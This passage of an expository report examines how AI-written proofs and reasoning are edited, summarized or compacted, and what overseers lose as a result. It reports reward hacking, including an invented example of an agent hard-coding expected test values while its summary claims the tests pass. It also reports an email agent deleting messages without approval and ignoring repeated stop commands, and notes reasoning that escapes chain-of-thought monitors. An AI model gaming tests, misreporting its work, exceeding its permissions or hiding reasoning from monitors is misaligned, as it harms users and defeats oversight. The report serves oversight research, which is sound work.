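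In the model's proof, the sizes of the number systems, relative to the first one, are powers of 3. The response includes the explanation that this "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues". Step 2 requires systems that stay within the real numbers until the square root of −1 is added at the end. A real system can become complex partway up a tower based on powers of 2, but not in one based on powers of 3. The edited proof doesn't give this as the reason for using powers of 3, though it does show that the systems stay real, so a reader could guess why 3 is convenient.

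Alon and colleagues say in a footnote that the reason for the 3-towers is unclear. Their only clue was one line in the chain of thought about possible "nuisances" with 2-towers. The editing seems to have kept the argument but lost an explanation that expert readers wanted.

The mathematicians may never have seen the model's response. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its train of thought. This seems inconsistent with the proof file, which prints the response in full. Either the magazine was referring to the full chain of thought, or the mathematicians worked from a draft that did not yet include the response.

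### The rewritten chain of thought

The third text, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is 125 pages long. Its abstract calls it a "rewritten summary", and OpenAI's announcement calls it an "abridged version". Neither says who or what rewrote it, what instructions were given, or whether anyone compared the result with the original. Scientific American reports that the model produced hundreds of pages, so it isn't clear how much is missing.

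The rewrite keeps much that a proof would leave out, including failed attempts. In one, the model takes d vectors of length 1 and plots the sums of all their subsets. This gives n = 2ᵈ points and ½·n·log₂ n pairs at distance 1, far fewer than Erdős's grid gives. In another, it tries the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which all have absolute value 1, but finds that they amount to ordinary grid vectors. The rewriter also left in some repetition, such as a formula for the size of a discriminant that appears three times within two pages near the end.

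The last few pages of the published reasoning explain the 3-towers at much greater length than the mathematicians' footnote suggests. The model lists the complications of the 2-tower, tries 3 instead and concludes that the later steps carry over unchanged. Alon and colleagues quote another passage, about number fields, that matches the published text word for word apart from their cuts, so they probably read this version or a closely related one. They may have missed the explanation, which comes more than a hundred pages in, or their copy may not have had it.

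One phrase shows why it matters that outsiders cannot compare this text with its source. In step 3, R has to be large enough that

ρ^f ≥ e^(−γf/2)

where ρ is the share of a disc of radius R that overlaps an equal disc centred 1 away. In the rewritten reasoning, the model chooses R "for this j", meaning separately for each number system in the tower. If R really had to grow along the tower, B would grow too, and δ = γ/(4B) could shrink to 0. The proof would then fail. Fortunately f cancels, because the condition is the same as ρ ≥ e^(−γ/2), so one R works for every system. The model's final response has it right, and the edited proof adds a remark on the order in which to choose the constants. The slip is harmless, but a reader can't tell whether the model made it or the rewriting introduced it.

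The same uncertainty affects what people infer about how the model works. In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Arul Shankar notes that most of the reasoning was devoted to finding a counterexample, and that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one and then worked methodically. Cutting can easily change both the proportions and the pace he describes. Shankar would have seen the same emphasis on finding a counterexample if a rewriter had removed more of the attempts to prove the conjecture than of the attempts to disprove it. Gowers adds that a lot of additional thought could lie behind each step the model writes down.

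### The mathematicians' version

The nine mathematicians' proof is about four pages long. It proves the same theorem as the model's proof and follows the same overall plan, but the argument differs in two places.

One difference between the proofs is the number of primes they use. Suppose the ideals in step 2 fall into at most H^f classes. Then γ = t·log 2 − log H, so the proof requires 2ᵗ to be larger than H. The model builds its first number system from ℓ primes, which makes log H grow roughly like ℓ·log ℓ. It then shows that t can be about ℓ²/100, so 2ᵗ exceeds H once ℓ is large enough. After reading this proof, Will Sawin suggested using a single prime and letting each of its factors appear up to k times. Each pair then offers k + 1 choices instead of 2, and k can be as large as necessary without changing the tower. Alon and colleagues call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle"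 in retrospect.

The other difference is in the tower, where the model used 3 to avoid a complication. The mathematicians use powers of 2 and handle the complication by requiring in the definition that every system stay real. They find this notation slightly simpler.

Their example uses the prime 101 and a tower built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, with k around 7.6 × 10¹⁷. It gives δ ≈ 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, while the model's proof gives no value for δ. OpenAI reports that Sawin has since shown δ = 0.014 is possible.

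The mathematicians' version would score poorly on a test of step coverage because it omits the cubic number system at the bottom of the model's tower, the calculation of its discriminant, and the comparison of ℓ² with ℓ·log ℓ. The new proof doesn't need these steps. The mathematicians could replace them because they understood what each one was for, but a program that only deletes text could not have found this proof.

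Anyone can compare this version with OpenAI's, and its authors describe it as human-verified. Having nine authors doesn't mean that nine people checked the proof independently, however. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the model's proof because he knew the theory of such towers, and he writes that it didn't take him long to be convinced. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

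The mathematicians also restored some of the history, tracing the idea behind step 2 to earlier work recorded by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, whom OpenAI does not cite among its 30 references. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the AI paper does not properly credit closely related ideas. She argues that readers would assume a human author didn't know the earlier work, but a model has in some sense read all of it. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought likely indicates that the model used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. OpenAI's edited proof cites them but the model's response does not, so in this respect the edited version gives a better account of the sources. The chain of thought is the best evidence of which sources the model relied on.

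The table summarizes how the four texts came about and how far outsiders can check them.

| Text | Who made it | Who can compare it with its source | Documented check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's final response | an internal OpenAI model | – | AI grading, then people at OpenAI |
| Edited proof | people at OpenAI, with AI tools | anyone | outside mathematicians confirmed a draft |
| Rewritten chain of thought | the abstract names nobody | only OpenAI | the abstract mentions none |
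| Digested proof | nine outside mathematicians | anyone | the authors' own |

Terence Tao's blog, What's new, published another account in July 2026, *A digestion of unit distance constructions*. It counts each pair of points twice, once in each direction, whereas OpenAI's proof counts each pair once. This doesn't affect the theorem, but someone comparing formulas from the two texts could mistake the factor of 2 for an error.

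### The First Proof submissions

OpenAI had already described a more informal process in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that their authors had solved but had not published solutions to when they set the challenge. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy. For some problems, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented, to make the proof easier to verify. They also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and in some cases chose the best of several attempts.

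Readers of the finished proofs can't tell these contributions apart. The preprint has an appendix of prompts, but OpenAI describes them as examples that aim to simulate its interactions with the models, so the appendix isn't a log of what people typed.

OpenAI thought at least five of the ten proofs were very likely correct. It had also thought the proof of the second problem was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. It did not explain what was wrong. Nothing suggests that the editing caused the error, which may have been in the model's first attempt, but nobody outside the company can check without the earlier drafts.

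### Ten results in August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten problems, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and afterwards the model formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI also released what it calls "a model's narration of its thinking process" for each result, and took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

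Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean files contain no `sorry` placeholders. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points to a file that lists the twelve main formal statements and the axioms each one uses. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had reviewed the formalization but peer review had not begun.

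The Lean files make it very unlikely that the theorems are wrong, provided that the twelve Lean statements correctly express them. The files are weaker evidence about the 249 pages of prose, because a model translating a written argument into Lean has to supply every step the manuscript omits, and Lean accepts the result even if nobody adds those steps to the manuscript. A list of the steps the model supplied would show where the prose is incomplete.

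The quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen tried to read one of the ten results from OpenAI's model Astra, a theorem about how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game falls when the players have to win many copies at once. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. In comments reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct but calls the account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". The account states the problem, then goes straight to the key construction and shows by calculation that it works. Yuen could not see from it why anyone would have tried that approach.

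Yuen similarly complained that the manuscript explains the routine setup at length but introduces the crucial construction, in its fourth section, as if it were obvious. Yuen writes that a paper like this would normally raise the suspicion that its authors had something to hide. thezvi adds that Elliot Glazer also thinks the weakest point of OpenAI's recent models is that they can't tell which parts of a proof people will find hard. This is a serious handicap when a model has to decide what to cut, because it could keep every routine line and still shorten the one passage that needs more explanation.

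### 722 papers in October

The next release was much larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

Verification varied widely. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This was a reasonable concern, since Xena found mismatches between OpenAI's papers and their Lean code.

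One of the papers, 199 pages long, proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this result in November. The paper's formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error in translating the theorem into formal language. Another paper takes 62 pages to settle whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions. It relies on two new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. A missing step in either result would have affected this proof too, even if someone had read its 62 pages carefully.

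By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. If each proof came from a different paper, 2.4% of the papers were affected. The real share of faulty papers could be much higher, because few can have been read carefully in four days. The counts do not separate omitted steps from other faults, or faults in the model's original argument from those introduced in the write-up, so they are no evidence that rewriting caused errors.

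### The dispute over the format

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains the October format as an attempt at transparency. The company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Along with the papers and Lean files, it published rules for revising and citing them, estimates of the computing used, and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. These statistics give outsiders a rough idea of how often the model failed, which the papers alone would not show. OpenAI also promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. In August, it had argued that attribution should reflect how a result came about, and that claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof would misrepresent it.

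In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all" even if it is correct. Cohn finds AI-written solutions cryptic, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. Human work often starts out that way too, but mathematicians try hard not to leave it in that state. Someone else then has to clean up the AI-written solutions, and the profession gives less credit for that than for the original discovery.

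Cohn is criticizing AI write-ups in general and is not asking for longer texts, since unnecessary complications are one of the complaints. The unit distance case supports part of the argument. Nine experts made the model's proof shorter and clearer than OpenAI's edited version, but only with a good deal of their own work. There may not be enough willing experts to do the same for each of the 722 papers.

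Leech and colleagues criticize OpenAI for releasing so little of the model's reasoning in October and for mislabeling what it did release. Only ten results, fewer than 3% of the 372 problems, came with the prompts and an account of the reasoning. They describe these accounts as compressed summaries of the model's attempts, which OpenAI "spuriously" calls "reasoning traces". OpenAI's announcement uses the more accurate phrase "summaries of the model's reasoning", so their objection to the label concerns wording elsewhere in the release.

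The wording matters because "trace" suggests a record of what happened, so readers could conclude that the model made no failed attempts beyond those shown. A summary may leave out attempts that didn't seem worth including. OpenAI's announcement gives transparency as the reason for publishing the summaries, but no reason for withholding the full text. If OpenAI let a few outside mathematicians compare the ten summaries with the original reasoning, they could report what kinds of material are missing, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish the originals.

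## Summaries that replace a model's reasoning

Anyone can compare OpenAI's edited unit distance proof with the model's response, but two common kinds of summary don't allow this comparison. AI companies show users a summary of a model's reasoning but withhold the original, and long-running agents continue from a summary of their earlier work without rereading the full history.

### What the companies show

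According to OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers who use the models through an API pay for every token of the chain of thought but receive at most a summary of it as readable text.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the customer gets a summary | on request | on request for the newest models, by default for some older ones | on request |
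| What writes the summary | a summarizer that depends on the model | a different model from the one that reasoned | the thinking model, in Google's description |
| What happens to the original | OpenAI stores it or returns it encrypted | Anthropic returns it encrypted | Google returns an encrypted representation |

The encrypted copy lets the model use its earlier reasoning in the next request, but the customer can't read it. Anthropic says no setting returns the raw text. A newer Google interface always includes the encrypted part, but the summary may be empty. Developers using OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini models complained in a forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that summaries were often missing just before the model used a tool, which is when an overseer might most want one.

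A few customers may be able to see the full reasoning. As of January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, told customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. The guide also says that the summarizer's prompt may change. If summaries began to contain fewer doubts, a customer couldn't tell whether the model had become more confident or the summarizer's prompt had changed.

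Full reasoning is easiest to get from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that host its open model to return the raw text by default, though its own hosted models don't. Much of the research on complete chains of thought therefore uses open models, and the results may not carry over to the models most people use.

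The companies' sample summaries show how much these texts can vary. Anthropic's sample for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 includes all three divisions, so it preserves the whole argument. OpenAI's sample, for a question about the capital of France, is in the first person and describes wanting to add a hint of the city's charm to the answer, so a reader could easily mistake it for the model's reasoning.

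### Reasons for summarizing

Raw reasoning is hard to read. In the user study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays a chain of thought as a diagram of its phases, participants described the model's strategy better with the diagram than with the raw text (a median of 1.5 versus 1.0 on a three-point scale). They also identified more of the ways the model had checked its work. The study was small, but it supports giving readers an overview. Participants could still read the original steps in every version, so making reasoning more readable doesn't require withholding them.

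Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold the text. A competitor could use it to train another model to imitate the one that wrote it, which is called distillation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cite distillation as a reason for restricting how customers reuse encrypted reasoning.

In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI gives safety as its reason for showing only summaries. One safety argument is that if a company publishes raw reasoning, it will want that reasoning to be polite and free of dangerous details. Training the model to write that way could also teach it to keep signs of bad behavior out of its reasoning, so the company's own monitors would detect less of that behavior. If users see only a summary, the company doesn't need to train the raw reasoning this way.

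Privacy is another reason to replace reasoning with a summary. An agent that sorts someone's email may copy names or medical details into its reasoning, and a summary for a third party can leave them out. Privacy and trade secrecy are good reasons not to publish the original reasoning, but weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

### What a tidy summary loses

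A summary can state the result and the main steps correctly and still give a false impression of how the model reached them. These invented examples show how:

| Chain of thought | Tidy summary | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2 and modulo 3 gave nothing. Try 5. | Working modulo 5 gives a contradiction. | two abandoned attempts |
| The smallest cube is probably 27. Check: 8 + 9 + 10 = 27. | Since 8 + 9 + 10 = 27, the smallest cube is 27. | the answer began as a guess |
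| I'm not sure this bound holds when r is close to 1. | The bound holds for r < 1. | a doubt |
| The tests keep failing, so I'll return the expected values directly. | Updated the function so that all tests pass. | a shortcut |

The first summary leaves out nothing that a reader who only wants the mathematics would need. In the second, the calculation shows that 27 is a sum of three consecutive integers but not that it is the smallest such cube. A reader who knew that the model had guessed would be more likely to notice the gap. The last summary is true, but it conceals that the function doesn't work.

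Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that companies' summaries of a model's reasoning may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, add unsupported claims, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They leave measuring these effects to future work.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares summaries with the original reasoning for 18 solutions to AIME problems by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 by GPT-5.6-Sol. The Claude originals were about five times as long as their summaries. In 9 of the 18 Claude solutions, the original stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that left out this early statement but kept the calculations made a check of a known answer look like an independent derivation. Another summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which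 was about formatting the answer, and contained no mathematics. The sample is small and all from competition mathematics, so it shows that these distortions happen but not how common they are elsewhere.

It is harder to say how much an overseer misses as a result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Algaba and colleagues in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. How much a summary or the full reasoning helped depended heavily on how capable the readers were and whether they could see the question. Yeadon and colleagues add that readers can sometimes do well on this task just by judging how hard the question is. An accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that the reader found a fault in the reasoning.

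Experiments that compare the full chain of thought with the answer alone give a rough upper limit on what a reader of an accurate summary would miss. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions that came with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the chain of thought acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer text did not. For two of the models, the figure was over 90%, partly because some of one model's outputs were cut off. A reader given an accurate summary and the answer should miss between none and 55.4% of these acknowledgments, depending on how many the summary keeps. By default, the newest Claude models show the reader only the answer.

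OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. For comparison, OpenAI chose other companies' models whose full reasoning it could read. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says in its *June August 2025 progress report* that it used chains of thought to find and catalogue *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The reasoning showed that the models knew the users didn't want this.

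### What the chain of thought itself leaves out

Even a perfect summary can mislead if the original reasoning doesn't mention what determined the answer. In the experiment with misleading hints, neither the chain of thought nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of the cases where it had influenced the answer.

Problems that the chain of thought never reveals are a separate loss from evidence that the summary omits. Let a be the share of problems that the chain of thought reveals, s the share of those for which the summary keeps the evidence, and r the share of those kept that the reader notices. The reader then detects a × s × r of all problems. With a = 88%, s = 70% and r = 80%, the reader detects 49%. A perfect summary (s = 100%) would raise this to 70%, and only a more complete chain of thought or a better reader could raise it further.

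A reader can misjudge a model's reasoning even when given all of it. Li, Ma and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's full reasoning about the code's security, that model's final answer and a reference answer. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels for DeepSeek-14B's analyses matched the human labels only 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, the jury recognized only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

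Readers also rely too much on the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for mistakes in 237 step-by-step solutions to physics questions. Giving the models the correct answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. It did not help when the final answer was right but the reasoning contained a mistake (−8 points, with a confidence interval from −20 to +3). When seven of the models were told that a faulty solution's wrong answer was the "known correct" one, they flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. A summary that keeps the conclusion and drops the doubtful steps would increase this reliance, because the reader has little else to judge by.

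An incomplete chain of thought can still be very useful. METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that a record of every cognitive step is a very high standard that most safety analyses may not need. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring planning or memory. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but a complicated plan is harder to carry out that way.

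Some newer models may do more of their reasoning without text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reprints a TechCrunch report, describes a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets OpenAI's Astra model do some reasoning outside its chain of thought. The reported use is limited, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worries that developers could extend the technique until almost none of the reasoning appears as text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring is a core goal of the company's research. A summarizer that works from text can't report reasoning done outside it.

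### One cycle of compaction

In compaction, the model itself has to rely on the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the cycle. An agent's history contains the user's messages, the model's responses and the results of actions such as reading a file. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the history approaches this limit, or earlier if long inputs are making the model less reliable, the system replaces it with a summary. In later steps, the model no longer sees anything the summary omits.

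Suppose a user asks an agent to find all positive integers n for which n+1 divides n²+5 and then use their sum in a longer calculation.

1. **History.** The agent writes n²+5 = (n+1)(n−1) + 6 and concludes that n+1 must divide 6.
2. **Summary.** "Task: find all integers n for which n+1 divides n²+5, and add them up. Progress: n+1 must divide 6."
3. **Continuation.** The agent lists n = −7, −4, −3, −2, 0, 1, 2 and 5, and gets a sum of −8.

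The positive solutions are 1, 2 and 5, so the sum should be 8. The summary dropped only the word "positive", and every later step was valid for the task as the summary described it. The next summary will probably record −8 as an established result. By then the list of solutions may be gone too, so the agent would have no reason to doubt the number.

Compaction is most dangerous for information that exists only in the text being compacted. If the summary had instead dropped the fact that n+1 divides 6, the agent could have worked it out again, but it can't work out that the user wanted positive integers.

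### How losses add up

If each compaction keeps an item with probability p, and the losses are independent, the item survives k compactions with probability pᵏ. An item with a 95% chance of surviving each compaction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. For the item to have a 95% chance of surviving all ten, each compaction would have to keep it with a probability of about 99.5%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured these losses in realistic tasks. In one benchmark, agents have to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not inspect. The instructions include three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original program. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted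 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

The first compaction kept 69% of the rules, and 36% were left after ten. Under the simple formula, in which every compaction independently keeps 69%, only about 3% would have been left. One likely reason for the difference is that some models lose most rules immediately, while others keep them for a long time. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

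Benchmark scores can hide the loss of these rules. Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction began, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The agents could still reread their work from files on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so the study does not show that losing the rules caused cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

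Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 19% of these instructions according to one judge model and 24.5% according to another. They omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that models mainly summarize what is needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a record of which files it must not touch.

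### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). She couldn't stop it remotely and had to intervene in person. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reprints, Yue writes that she had told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

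Her explanation accounts for how the deletions began but not why they continued. Yue's screenshots show that she told the agent to stop several times within about three minutes, and it kept going. She sent those messages after the compaction, so it couldn't have removed them.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes constraints that compaction deletes from constraints that are still in a long context but have less effect on the model. When a model violates a constraint, an overseer can tell which happened by checking whether the summary includes it. The model ignored the constraint if it is there, but may have followed the summary correctly if it is not.

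Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b. They ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five messages that told the agent to continue without permitting deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the constraint (37%), and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

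They then tested other instructions by inserting 15 constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and checking whether the summaries still contained them. As with planting omissions to test a checker, the researchers knew in advance what to look for. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived, but the rate varied greatly by setting. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer conversations, kept between 6.7% and 98%. Some of the tests were unusually hard because the chat histories combined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as no longer applicable. But when Wang and colleagues used 126 constraints from real software tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

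### Safeguards

The most effective safeguard in Wang and colleagues' tests was to store the constraints outside the summary. A separate program extracts them from the conversation and appends the list to each summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints in all three of their main settings, and models then complied with them 93–96% of the time. If the system copies the stored list unchanged each time, a constraint can be lost only during extraction, so one with a 90% chance of entering the list would still have a 90% chance of being there after ten compactions. The program can still miss an instruction, so users should be able to see and correct the list.

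The alternatives have drawbacks:

- **Asking the summarizer to keep constraints.** A prompt written for this purpose helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% in the chat setting, where the separate program kept 90.3%.
- **Repeating the instruction after compaction.** This reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and restating one rule may not correct that. The user also has to know that a compaction has taken place.
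- **Compacting earlier.** Summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the constraints in one setting. But shorter histories mean more compactions, and ten that each keep an item with probability 0.9 would together keep it with probability 0.35.
- **Saving the full history to a file.** Salle and colleagues found that this did not improve the agents' scores. An agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to look for it. The file does let a person compare the summary with the original later.

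For actions that are hard to undo, the software can enforce the rule itself. If the email program requires the user to confirm before it deletes anything, it doesn't matter whether the agent's summary kept the instruction.
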